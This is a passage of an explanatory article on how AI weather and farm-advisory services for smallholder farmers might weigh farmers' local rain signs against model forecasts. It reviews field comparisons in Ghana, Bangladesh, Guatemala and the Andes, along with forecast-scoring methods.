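# When AI advisory systems should defer to local practitioner knowledge over model predictions

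## What do farmers and AI advisers each base their forecasts on?

AI systems now send weather forecasts and farming advice to tens of millions of smallholder farmers, families who work small plots of land, many with only rain to water their crops. Nearly 500 million small family farms support more than two billion people, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). Many of these farmers also make their own forecasts from winds, animals, plants and long experience of their land, and these sometimes disagree with the AI forecasts.

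A farmer in Ada East, a coastal district of Ghana, might have her maize seed ready in March when a phone message forecasts that the rains will start next week. Her own signs point to a late start: thick morning dew, a night sky full of stars, and no early flowers on the honey tree. If she plants and the rain stops after a few days, the seedlings may die and she will have to buy seed again. If she waits and the message was right, she will lose part of the growing season.

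The farmer and her message are invented, but the signs are real. Gbangou, van Slobbe and colleagues collected them from 32 experienced farmers in five Ada East communities and reported them in *Harnessing Local Forecasting Knowledge on Weather and Climate in Ghana*.

### Signs and models

People make local forecasts from signs they observe where they live. The Ada East farmers described 34 such signs. They expect rain within one to three days when they see a red circle around the sun at sunset, within two days when ants carry food or eggs to their holes, and within one day when goats gather and run together in the evening. When the Jacobin cuckoo calls a lot from February on, they expect the rainy season to start in a week or two.

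The same sign can mean different things at different times of year, so farmers need to know when each meaning applies. Heavy dew overnight points to a dry day the next day, while a lot of dew in March and April points to a late start to the rains. Fierce sun during the rainy season means rain within a week, but at Christmas it points to a good season the following year.

Some of the signs make obvious physical sense, such as a strong wind off the sea or thick cloud building over it. But farmers in Ada East expect a poor season in a leap year, and it is hard to see how the calendar could affect the rain. That's a reason to test the signs one by one instead of accepting or dismissing them all.

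A scientific forecast comes from a physical, statistical or AI model of the weather or climate. A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, enters today's measurements, and uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate the conditions in each box a few minutes later. It repeats this step until it has a forecast for next week. Many national weather offices can't run these models because they require a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from past weather data how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one called AIFS, which learned everything from data. Google's NeuralGCM combines learned components with a core of physical equations.

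Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that AI weather models now match or beat the best physical models on many measures, using a fraction of the computing power. A researcher on the Indian forecasting project told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that such models can run on desktop computers. A weather office without a supercomputer can now produce its own forecasts and tune them to what its farmers need to know.

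Farmers also base their forecasts on a much smaller area than models do. A farmer reads signs on her own land and in the sky above it, while a model can track a weather system across an ocean. But the model gives one forecast for a large area, and a storm can soak one village and miss the next. Ghana's meteorological agency issues its daily forecast for a coastal zone much bigger than Ada East, and a commercial forecast that Gbangou and colleagues also tested had a resolution of about 30 kilometres.

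### Tomorrow, the next weeks and the season

Forecasts for different time ranges are almost different products. India's Ministry of Earth Sciences (2026) describes five-day forecasts of rain, temperature, humidity, cloud and wind for each district and block (a subdivision of a district), with a rougher outlook for the following week. Local units turn these into farm advice every Tuesday and Friday. Of the 34 short-range signs in Ada East, 22 cover a similar period, predicting weather one to fourteen days ahead, usually within three days.

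At a range of two to four weeks, the most valuable forecast is usually of the onset, the start of rain that lasts long enough to plant by. Early rain followed by a damaging dry spell is a false onset. Onset is therefore hard to forecast, because the forecaster has to predict both the first wet spell and whether a long dry spell will follow. Under the definition Aitken and colleagues use, forecasting onset 15 days ahead requires a 45-day rainfall forecast, which is further ahead than current AI weather models can predict rain with skill.

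A seasonal forecast covers a whole season, usually giving the chances of below-normal, normal and above-normal rain. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) reported that the India Meteorological Department projected below-normal rain for the 2026 monsoon, with a 60% chance that it would be deficient. The other 12 Ada East signs are also used to forecast the season, including when the rains will start and stop and whether there will be plenty.

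Accuracy over one forecast period is weak evidence of accuracy over another. Frogs that reliably croak the day before rain don't help a farmer predict how wet June will be, and a model that predicts tomorrow's weather well may be no more accurate than the historical record a month ahead.

Official forecasts are sometimes wrong. On 15 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, by 26 May, five days earlier than usual. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes a delayed monsoon and erratic June rains that left farmers less time to sow. In 2025 the monsoon reached the south early, so most people expected early rain further north too. It then stopped for nearly three weeks, a pause that a new AI-based forecast had correctly predicted.

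### Forecast messages and chatbots

That 2025 forecast went out through the larger of the two kinds of AI adviser now in use, the forecast message. The sender pushes a short text, voice call or WhatsApp note to a list of phone numbers, and the farmer doesn't have to ask for anything. India's agriculture ministry texted weekly onset forecasts, a blend of two AI weather models and historical rainfall statistics, to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The government of Odisha reached nearly a million more by voice message. A year earlier, a pilot had texted ordinary seasonal rainfall forecasts to 8.6 million farmers, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. (Precision Development is a nonprofit that designs and tests such messages.)

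The programme has grown since. India's AI-based weather advisories have "so far" reached about 52.8 million farmers, according to a ministerial reply to parliament reported in IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). That may be a running total rather than one season's audience. Farmers in Telangana can now get the 2026 monsoon forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. The voice notes and images help those who don't read easily.

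India's Press Information Bureau reports that in 2025, between 31% and 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. This figure is more useful than the number of farmers who received a message, since they may not have read it or acted on it. But it shows only that farmers responded, and the minister told parliament that the government had made no specific assessment of AI's overall effect on farming.

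The second kind of adviser is a chatbot, and the farmer starts the conversation. She types or speaks a question, perhaps about a pest, a price or whether to sow, and gets an answer in her own language. FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, had reached more than 1.6 million farmers by June 2026 and given over 8 million answers in 16 languages, according to Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*. By September, the OpenAI Foundation put the number of FarmerChat users at over 2.1 million.

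India's government launched its own system in February 2026, with an app, a web portal, a voice chatbot and a telephone helpline. According to IndiAgri, the ministry counted a little over 300,000 farmers served and 7.2 million questions handled. The figure of more than 140 million in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* looks like a count of the farmers the system is meant for. Chatbots are still used much less than text messages, though the people who use them seem to come back.

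In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company OpenAI, announced $60 million for six organisations to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years, or 60 cents a farmer. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather agencies tailor AI weather models. Precision Development will turn the forecasts into practical advice, and Digital Green will build them into FarmerChat. The plan also mentions farmers reporting back on what happened on their land and whether the forecast was right. If that works, somebody will have to decide what to do when a farmer's report contradicts the model.

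### The range of deference

Deference here means how much weight an adviser gives a practitioner's judgement relative to its own prediction, from none to all. Suppose the model behind the message in Ada East gives a 70% chance that the rains start next week, and the farmer, going by the signs she watches, would say 20%. The adviser sends 70% if it gives her view no weight and 20% if it gives her view full weight. At a weight of 0.4, it sends 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70%, or 50%. A forecast that combines the two by a stated rule like this is a hybrid forecast.

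The adviser can also show both views and let the farmer weigh them, or send no forecast. Aitken and colleagues argue for sending none whenever a forecast would be no more accurate than what farmers already expect. Some farmers take a forecast at face value, so one less accurate than their own expectations would leave them worse off.

A forecast texted to 38 million people can't be adjusted when one of them disagrees, so its designers have to decide in advance, for everyone, whether to defer to local knowledge. They do this by choosing what goes into the forecast and when to withhold it. A chatbot has to make this decision each time a farmer objects.

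### What a farmer may know better

When the farmer in Ada East replies that she isn't planting yet, she could mean several things, and they call for different responses.

A farmer may know what is happening on her land now, for example that last night's rain missed her field or that the soil is still hard a hand's depth down. Facts like these are private information, meaning they are relevant to the decision and available to the farmer but not to the model. Because she has observed them herself, an adviser would need a strong reason to contradict her, such as a gauge reading from the next field.

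A farmer may base her forecast on local signs such as the dew and the honey tree, while an AI adviser bases its forecast on a model. Neither forecast should be preferred by default. Someone can compare them by recording both and counting how often each matches the weather that follows.

A farmer also knows what her household can afford to risk. Suppose planting early gains her 20 (in any currency) if the rains hold and costs her 80 if they fail. Early planting then pays on average only when the chance of failure is below 20%. A neighbour with irrigation might gain the same 20 but lose only 20 in a bad year, so for him it pays at anything below 50%. If both receive and believe a forecast of a 30% chance of a false onset, she should wait and he should plant. Aitken and colleagues use the same 30% figure to argue for sending farmers probabilities instead of instructions, since the forecaster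 doesn't know who has irrigation, savings or a relative with a job in town. An adviser would be wrong to treat her refusal to plant early as disagreement with the forecast.

### How to score a forecast

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can settle only the dispute about what will happen. The usual method starts with a table of four counts. In this made-up example, yes-or-no rain forecasts cover 100 days, 30 of which had rain.

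| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain forecast** | 24 hits | 14 false alarms | 38 |
| **No rain forecast** | 6 misses | 56 correct dry forecasts | 62 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The forecasts were right on 80 days out of 100. That sounds good until one notices that a forecaster who said "dry" every single day would have been right on 70. Gbangou and colleagues therefore use measures that treat rainy and dry days separately:

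- The hit rate is the share of rainy days that the forecaster caught: 24 / 30 = 0.80.
- The false alarm rate is the share of dry days with a wrong forecast of rain: 14 / 70 = 0.20.
- The Hanssen-Kuipers score, or HK score, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A perfect forecaster scores 1. One who always says "dry" scores 0, and so does one who always says "rain".
- The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that no rain followed: 14 / 38 = 0.37.

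The false alarm rate, which is the share of dry days for which rain was forecast, is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of rain forecasts that were wrong. A farmer deciding how far to rely on a forecast of rain needs the ratio, which depends heavily on how often it rains. If the same forecaster kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate in a drier season, with only 10 rainy days in 100, there would be 8 hits and 18 false alarms. The HK score would still be 0.60, but the false alarm ratio would rise from 0.37 to 0.69, meaning most forecasts of rain would be wrong.

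Probability forecasts need other measures. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gave a 30% chance on each of the 100 days above would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between one day and another.

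The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Announcing 30% every day, as climatology (a forecast made only from the historical record) would here, scores 0.21. The yes-or-no forecasts in the table, read as 100% and 0%, score 0.20, only slightly better, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The same forecaster could lower the score to 0.14, without changing the signs or model behind the forecasts, by saying 63% instead of "rain" and 10% instead of "dry", which is how often rain followed each. The score would probably be a little worse on new days, because those percentages come from the days being scored.

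## Which is more accurate for tomorrow's rain, local signs or a scientific forecast?

In the few places where researchers have compared them, scientific forecasts have usually predicted the next day's rain slightly more accurately than farmers' signs. The best signs have been about as accurate as the forecasts, and combining the two has improved accuracy in some places and reduced it in others.

The evidence is thin because it comes from four areas, mostly over one or two rainy seasons, and from overlapping teams at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. *The performance of Climate Information Service* (Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2024) identifies only two earlier studies that measured the accuracy of local forecasts, both from Ghana. Still, even one season of rain gauge readings tests accuracy better than most other research on local forecasts, which records what people think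 of them.

### Why some signs work

A halo forms when light from the sun or moon bends through ice crystals in thin, high cloud. This cloud often spreads out ahead of a rain system or from the top of a distant thunderstorm, so the halo can be the first visible sign of rain still hours away. Its inner edge is reddish, which fits the red circle that farmers in Ada East describe. The sign isn't perfect, because high cloud also passes over many places without rain following.

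Wind off the sea also makes sense as a sign of rain. On a sunny day the land heats up faster than the water, the air over the land rises, and damp air flows in from the sea to replace it, bringing some of the moisture a storm needs. The farmers' reading of heavy overnight dew as a sign of a dry day makes sense too. Dew forms on clear, calm nights, and Gbangou and colleagues connect it with a stable atmosphere, which has little of the rising air that builds storm clouds.

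Local signs such as dew are measurements made without instruments. A farmer who checks the dew is checking cloud, wind and humidity at the exact spot where she needs the forecast.

Animal signs are harder to judge. Frogs and ants might react to humidity or air pressure before people notice a change, which would make them crude instruments too, but Gbangou and colleagues tested only whether the signs worked, not why.

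Some farmers in Ada East expect rain within two days of seeing a half moon, and judge from the position of the shadow whether it will fall inland or near the coast. No known mechanism connects the moon's shape to rain, and there is good reason to doubt one exists, because the moon's phase is the same in Ada East and the Sahara on any given night. Astronomers can also calculate the phases centuries ahead, so if a half moon reliably meant rain, rain could be predicted that far ahead too.

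A plausible mechanism doesn't guarantee a useful sign. Gbangou and colleagues scored eight common signs and listed seven as having some skill. The one they left out was thick cloud building over the sea, which is among the most plausible signs. Perhaps the rain fell somewhere else, since the farmers warned that rain from such clouds can be patchy.

Farmers also can't see a storm that is still over Benin or Nigeria and moving towards them, but a satellite can. Since the two kinds of forecast go wrong for different reasons, it's reasonable to hope that a combination would be more accurate than either one.

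### The test in Ada East

In 2019 Gbangou and colleagues recruited 22 farmers, trained them to recognise local signs, and gave them an app with a picture for each sign. The team handed out 20 rain gauges. For 105 days, from 5 April to 17 July, the farmers reported the signs they saw and the rain they measured. The researchers turned each sign into a forecast, using the meaning experienced farmers had given it two years earlier, and checked whether more than 1 mm of rain fell in the next 24 hours.

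The halo had an HK score of 0.56, the best of the eight signs that farmers saw often enough to score. The national forecast scored 0.50, and the forecast from meteoblue, a commercial weather company, scored 0.59. Most signs did much worse than the halo, and the average was 0.22. They correctly predicted between 75% and 90% of rainy days, but the weaker ones did so by forecasting rain nearly all the time, with false alarm rates as high as 80%.

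The meteoblue score is probably too high. It comes from archived simulations by whichever model best suited the place and period, and nobody could have known in advance which one that would be. Gbangou and colleagues warn that the forecast farmers see on the day might be much less accurate.

The scoring also put the signs at a disadvantage. A halo is supposed to mean rain within one to three days, but a halo on Monday followed by rain on Wednesday counted as a false alarm. However, "rain within three days" is an easy forecast to get right in a rainy season. If it rains on 30% of days, and each day is independent of the last, about 66% of three-day periods will have some rain anyway.

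Gbangou and colleagues scored the 255 possible combinations of eight signs. The average HK score rose from 0.22 for one sign to 0.80 for all eight, exceeding the national forecast's score at three signs and meteoblue's at four. However, farmers seldom saw many signs at the same time, and they saw the highest-scoring combinations least often.

That makes the 0.80 hard to interpret. Suppose each sign appears before 80% of rainy days and 50% of dry ones, independently of the others, for an HK score of 0.30. A farmer who forecasts rain only when two signs appear together catches 64% of rainy days (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly forecasts rain on 25% of dry ones, which raises her score to 0.39. If she waits for all eight signs, she has almost no false alarms but catches only 17% of rainy days, and her score falls to 0.16.

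The 0.80 probably describes only the few days on which all eight signs agreed. It is unlikely to be the score for forecasting rain when all eight appear and dry weather the rest of the time, because the signs would then have had to appear together before nearly every rain, and such days were rare. It's useful to know that the days when all the signs agree are predictable, but on most days a farmer has only one or two signs to go on.

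Gbangou and colleagues turned the result into a rule for choosing between the two. A farmer who sees two signs or fewer should follow the scientific forecast, one who sees three can follow either, and one who sees four or more should follow the signs. An AI adviser could apply this rule by asking only how many signs the farmer sees, and it would defer only when the local evidence was strong. This design is attractive, but the rule has several weaknesses.

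The researchers set the thresholds where the scores crossed in the same 105 days of data, and they didn't report a score for the rule as a whole. They say significance tests will need more years of data. They also chose the farmers for their knowledge and willingness to take part, so other people might read the signs less well.

Counting signs also ignores what each one predicts. Heavy dew, one of the eight signs, points to a dry day, so a farmer who sees it along with three signs of rain counts four signs, even though only three predict rain. Counting also gives a halo and a bird call equal weight, although the halo scored far better.

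Some of the signs' advantage may also exist only because the national forecast's coastal zone was too big. If the national office issued forecasts for smaller zones, the point at which a farmer should switch to her own signs would probably change.

### Two ways to measure the same rain

The switching rule would have been almost useless in Bangladesh. Farmers there told Sutanto and colleagues that they saw at most two signs a day, and often only one, so under the rule they would have followed the scientific forecast every time.

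The Bangladesh test covered five districts from October 2021 to August 2022. Farmers met at 16 "weather schools" to discuss forecasts, and most sent in their own forecasts before nine each morning, based mainly on animals such as ants, frogs and dragonflies. The researchers compared an average of about 85 days of local forecasts with archived one-day forecasts from meteoblue.

They checked both forecasts against two records of rainfall. One was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre makes it by feeding billions of old observations into a model, and it gives one value for each square of land about 31 km across. The other was the national weather service's rain gauge readings.

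Against ERA5, the local forecasts had an HK score of 0.55 and the scientific forecasts 0.54. Against the gauges, both scored 0.36. The scores therefore depended far more on the rainfall record than on whether the forecast was local or scientific. Sutanto and colleagues also found a gap between the records over many seasons, when they scored meteoblue alone from 1985 to 2018. It got 0.66 against ERA5 and 0.49 against the gauges.

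The gauges were probably part of the problem. They are in or near cities and airports, more than 10 km from the farming villages, so a correct forecast of rain in a village can be counted as a false alarm. About half of all rain forecasts were wrong when checked against the gauges, compared with roughly a tenth when checked against ERA5.

Local forecasts gained as much as scientific ones from the switch to ERA5, even though they don't come from a coarse-grid model, as ERA5 and the scientific forecasts do. This suggests that ERA5 doesn't simply favour scientific forecasts. Too much light rain in ERA5 could excuse false alarms from either kind of forecast, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the false alarms remained when the researchers ignored all rain below 1 mm a day.

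The tie between local and scientific forecasts is also less certain than it looks. Sutanto and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which estimates how likely a match between forecasts and outcomes would be by luck alone. When compared with the gauges, the scientific forecasts missed the usual 5% threshold in Khulna and Rajshahi, and the local forecasts missed it in Mymensingh and Patuakhali. Both met it only in Sylhet.

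The test also favoured the farmers in one respect, because it included only days when they had seen a sign. On other days, only the model made a forecast. A farmer who needs to know every day whether to spread fertiliser would consider the missing local forecasts a serious gap, and this may be one reason farmers in Bangladesh rated the scientific forecast more highly than their own.

### Forecasting rain if either source does

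Sutanto and colleagues combined the two sources in a simple hybrid that forecasts rain whenever either the farmers or the model do. Against rain gauge records, the hybrid scored 0.39, slightly better than the 0.36 of each source alone. It caught 91% of rainy days, but 53% of its rain forecasts were false alarms.

Forecasting rain whenever either source does raises both hits and false alarms. In an invented example, two independent forecasters each have a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. Both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of rainy days, so the either-source rule catches 91%. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dry days, so the rule wrongly forecasts rain on the other 36%. The last column below assumes that it rains on 30% of days, and the bottom row gives the opposite rule, which forecasts rain only when both sources do.

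| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | HK score | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rain if either forecasts it | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Rain only if both forecast it | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The either-source rule has the best HK score, but it isn't the best rule for every decision. Suppose a farmer has harvested her groundnuts and needs several dry days to cure them in the sun. Unexpected rain could make them sprout, while a false alarm would only delay her briefly, so she'd want a warning if either source predicts rain. But if she's about to sow expensive seed in dry soil because rain is forecast, a false alarm could ruin her, so she would do better to wait until both sources predict rain.

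The rule also doesn't always raise the HK score. A second forecaster can add hits only on rainy days that the first one missed, and false alarms only on dry days that the first one got right. The more accurate the first forecaster is, the fewer hits the second can add and the more false alarms it can cause.

*DROP app* (Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule in northern Ghana with an app that shows farmers both local and scientific forecasts. The test was fairer than the one in Bangladesh because it used live meteoblue forecasts and rain gauges in the farming communities. The hybrid predicted rain if more than half the farmers did, or if the model gave a chance above 50%. It scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the local forecasts and 0.59 for the scientific forecast.

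The reported rates imply that the scientific forecast correctly predicted about 40 of the 47 rainy days, with 21 false alarms. The hybrid correctly predicted about 43, with 31 false alarms, so it gave farmers about three more correct warnings but ten more false ones.

With so few rainy days, each HK score has a standard error of about 0.07 or 0.08, assuming the days are independent. The gap of 0.05 between the hybrid and the scientific forecast could easily be due to chance. Even the scientific forecast's lead of 0.13 over the farmers is uncertain.

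Sutanto and colleagues still recommend developing the hybrid, because farmers may trust a forecast more if it includes their own knowledge, and one forecast is less confusing than two that disagree. Both points may be right, but they concern whether farmers accept a forecast, and on accuracy alone there was no reason to prefer the hybrid to the scientific forecast.

The rule did worst in the highlands of Guatemala, where Paparrizos, Vignola and Sutanto worked with 28 farmers during the 2022 rainy season (*Integrating user- and data-driven weather forecasts*). Both sources did poorly there. The scientific forecasts scored 0.24 and the local ones 0.21, perhaps because weather models predict mountain rain poorly, and the data covered only August to October.

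The Guatemalan hybrid combined two weak forecasts. Paparrizos and colleagues say they couldn't calculate an HK score for it because it had no misses and no correct dry forecasts. That means it forecast rain every day, which amounts to a score of 0, or no skill.

| Where, and how researchers measured the rain | Scientific | Local | Either-source hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, ERA5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
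| Bangladesh, distant gauges | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Northern Ghana, gauges in the communities | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Guatemala, gauges near the communities | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0 |

Some of these results are surprisingly close to the scores we would calculate by assuming the forecasters are independent. For the hybrid in Bangladesh, judged against ERA5, the calculated and measured scores are both 0.65. For northern Ghana, the calculated score is 0.52 and the measured score is 0.54.

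It does less well for Bangladesh against the gauges, where it predicts 0.32 and the hybrid scored 0.39. The hybrid had fewer false alarms than two independent forecasters would have produced, so the farmers and the model must often have been counted as wrong on the same days. We would expect this if, on some of those days, rain fell in the village but not at the gauge 10 km away. These figures are averages over five districts, so this is only a hint, but it fits the suspicion that the gauges made both forecasts look worse than they were.

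### Letting a machine learn the rule

A fixed rule treats every sign and every scientific forecast the same way. Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation hybrid precipitation forecasts that integrate Indigenous knowledge*, used machine learning instead, again in northern Ghana. According to Wageningen University & Research's *ML-CLIMATE*, they trained algorithms to predict the measured rainfall from global models' scientific forecasts and local signs that students had collected in the field.

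One of the best versions combined two random forests. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts days using a series of simple questions, such as whether farmers reported ants and whether the model forecast rain. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest predicts the outcome that most of its trees predict. Unlike the switching rule and the either-source rule, a system like this can learn that a halo is a stronger sign than a bird call, that dew suggests dry weather, or that a sign is useful mainly when the scientific forecast is uncertain.

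The hybrid forecast did far better than the simple rules. *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts That Integrate Indigenous Knowledge* (Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues, 2026) reports an HK score of 0.79 for the hybrid, 0.50 for the scientific forecast and 0.37 for the local one, measured with four rain gauges in the field. The hybrid was right 92% of the time, the scientific forecast 69% and the local one 65%.

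One figure in the 2025 abstract doesn't fit these numbers. The abstract gives the hybrid's gain in accuracy as 23% over the scientific forecast and 33% over the local one. The first figure matches the percentage-point difference between 92% and 69%. But the difference between 92% and 65% is 27 points, or 42% in relative terms. The relative gain over the *scientific* forecast is 33%, so the abstract may mix up two calculations. The two abstracts may also draw on different sets of days. Either way, the hybrid is well ahead of both forecasts.

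A bigger worry is how the researchers chose the test days. Rain comes in spells, so if they picked the days at random, a wet Tuesday in the test might fall between a wet Monday and a wet Wednesday in the training data. With four gauges in the same region, one storm could even appear in both the training data and the test. The score would then partly reflect memorization, and the system would do worse in a new season.

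The abstracts don't give the number of test days or say how the researchers separated them from the training days. However, Sutanto and Bosdijk (2024) have deposited the materials in a public archive as *Data and script used in the paper*, so other researchers can check the split. The strictest split would train the system on some seasons and test it on another, or hold out a whole village for testing.

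It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the farmers. A machine-learning system can improve a scientific forecast without any local signs, for example by correcting for a tendency to forecast rain too often in a particular place. Models that learn only from weather data have beaten physical models at one-day rain forecasts in the tropics. To find out what the signs add, researchers could train one random forest on the scientific forecast alone and another on the forecast plus the signs, then compare them on the same unseen season.

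That comparison should also include one of the new AI weather models, since none of these studies tested local signs against one. A sign that improves an old 30-kilometre forecast might add nothing to a better one. The answer matters to farmers too, because Wageningen University & Research says the algorithm is already on its way into the DROP app.

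## Which is more accurate for the season ahead?

Nobody has enough evidence to say. Researchers have checked very few local seasonal forecasts against measured rain, mostly over only one or two seasons. Scientific seasonal forecasts have a longer but patchy record, and they can be weak at planting time. The best-explained local sign, the brightness of a star cluster seen from the Andes, seems to have been about as accurate as the scientific forecasts of its day, probably because both depend on the temperature of the Pacific Ocean.

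### Why anyone can forecast a season

Forecasts for particular days lose most of their value after about two weeks, because small errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast unreliable. A seasonal forecaster instead estimates how likely the season as a whole is to be wetter or drier than usual. This doesn't require knowing which days will be wet, just as someone who knows a die is loaded towards six can expect more sixes in the next hundred throws without being able to predict the next one.

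The ocean is the main thing that shifts the odds of a wet or dry season. In a normal year, steady winds push warm surface water towards the western Pacific. Every few years the winds weaken and the warm water spreads back east, which is called El Niño. Tropical storms follow the warm water, and this changes the winds and rainfall over much of the world. The ocean gains and loses heat slowly, so an El Niño developing in June will usually still be there in December. Forecasters measure the Pacific, run a model forward from those measurements, and estimate how the odds of rain change in each region.

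El Niño typically dries southern Africa, Indonesia and Central America, weakens the South Asian monsoon and brings heavier rain to the Horn of Africa, according to Harvard's Salata Institute. Seasonal forecasts tend to be most useful in places like these during the months when the effect is strong. Forecasters have much less information to work with where the Pacific has little influence on rainfall.

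Skill can also vary within one region. In his doctoral thesis, *Best of Both Worlds*, Nyadzi (2020) compared 30 years of seasonal forecasts for northern Ghana with a reconstruction of the weather from 1981 to 2010. The forecasts came from System 4, a physical model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has since replaced. They could be used to distinguish wetter years from drier ones over much of the region. They were most skillful for September to November, less so for June to August, and least for March to May, when they had skill only in scattered areas. That's unfortunate for farmers, who often lose seed at the start of the season because the first rains are late or unreliable.

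Forecasts made two months ahead were nearly as good as those made just before the season. This makes sense if the skill comes from the ocean, which doesn't change much in two months.

### What the three categories leave out

Forecasters usually define below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rain by sorting past seasons by total rainfall and splitting them into three equal groups. Climatology therefore gives each category about a 33% chance. For 2018, Ghana's meteorological agency gave northern Ghana a 35% chance of above-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 30% of below-normal, which is almost the same as having no forecast. A farmer who would switch to a fast-maturing variety only if a dry season were more likely than not has no reason to change her plans.

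The categories are also wide. The agency counted anything from 740 to 1,230 mm as near normal, so one near-normal season can have over 60% more rain than another. The total also leaves out timing. In a 900 mm season, the rain could start on time and fall every few days, or it could start a month late and then stop for three weeks, killing the maize.

### Reading El Niño in the stars

In late June, farmers in the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia climb hills to watch the Pleiades, a small star cluster, appear before dawn. If the stars look big and bright, the farmers expect good rains from October and plant their potatoes at the usual time. If the stars look dim, they expect late, sparse rain and delay planting by several weeks. A text from about 1600 describes people judging the coming year this way.

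The anthropologist Ben Orlove and the climate scientists John Chiang and Mark Cane explained why this might work in *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino* (2000) and, at greater length, in *Etnoclimatología de los Andes* (2004). They began with descriptions of the practice in 12 villages. Sternlof (2000) reports in *Science And Folklore Converge In Andean Weather Forecasts Based On The Stars* that some villagers watch for about ten days and others only on 24 June, the festival of San Juan. But nearly everything the villagers look for depends on how clear the air is. On a clear night a person can see 11 stars in the cluster instead of six, and the cluster looks about 25% wider.

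The researchers then checked rainfall records from four weather stations, covering July 1962 to June 1988, and found that El Niño years were drier. October was drier too, which suggests a late start to the season. Potato harvests in Puno, in the middle of the region, were also smaller in those years.

High cloud seemed a more likely cause of the stars' dimming in June than Saharan dust, which the team had suspected first, because satellites showed little dust over the Andes. In El Niño years, one set of satellite data showed more high cloud in late June to the north-east, where the farmers look. Using measurements from a second instrument, which could detect ice clouds too thin to see from the ground, Orlove and colleagues estimated that the Pleiades look between 1.1 and 2.5 times dimmer in an El Niño year than in a normal one. Even very thin cloud dims the cluster because it is low in the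 sky when the farmers watch it, so its light passes through a lot of air.

El Niño also makes the high winds over the Andes blow more often from the west, which holds back the moist Amazon air that brings most of the rain. Because El Niño causes both the cloud and the drought, and the cloud comes first, a farmer can learn something about the ocean by watching her own sky.

The method's accuracy is less certain. Orlove and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 between high cloud in late June and rain in the following season, so more cloud went with less rain. They equate this with forecasts that are right about 65% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for scientific forecasts made equally far ahead.

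I would not put much weight on that lead. A correlation of 0.3 means 65% accuracy if cloud and rain each fall into two equally common categories, such as "cloudy" and "clear". If they vary smoothly, along bell curves, the same correlation means correctly predicting whether a season will be in the wetter or drier half only 60% of the time. The satellite cloud record began in 1983, so the correlation can rest on about 20 Junes at most. With 20 pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in five.

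The separate links in the explanation are better supported than the overall link between cloud and rain. The link between El Niño and Andean rain rests on 26 years of station records, and later work with fuller data strengthened it. The overall correlation is weak, as one would expect when each link is imperfect. If El Niño had a correlation of 0.5 with cloud and 0.6 with rain, the correlation between cloud and rain would be only about 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6).

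The evidence above tests satellite measurements of cloud, and farmers' own observations may be more or less accurate. Orlove and colleagues found only five cases in which a researcher wrote down a village's prediction in June and later checked the result. All five predictions were correct, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if good and bad years were equally common. Farmers near Lake Titicaca, who also watch flowers and birds, were right in three more seasons. But researchers may be more likely to write up a prediction that came true.

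Two of the five also don't fit the El Niño explanation. In June 1973 the stars were dim and a poor harvest followed, but the Pacific was in La Niña, the opposite, cool phase, which usually brings the region more rain. In June 1987 the stars were bright during a strong El Niño, and the harvest was good. Either the farmers were lucky in those years or the stars reflected something besides El Niño.

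If the Pleiades show only whether an El Niño is developing, they add nothing to a model that already uses Pacific temperatures, and a hybrid forecast that averages the two would count the same evidence twice.

### Damp stones and frosted flowers

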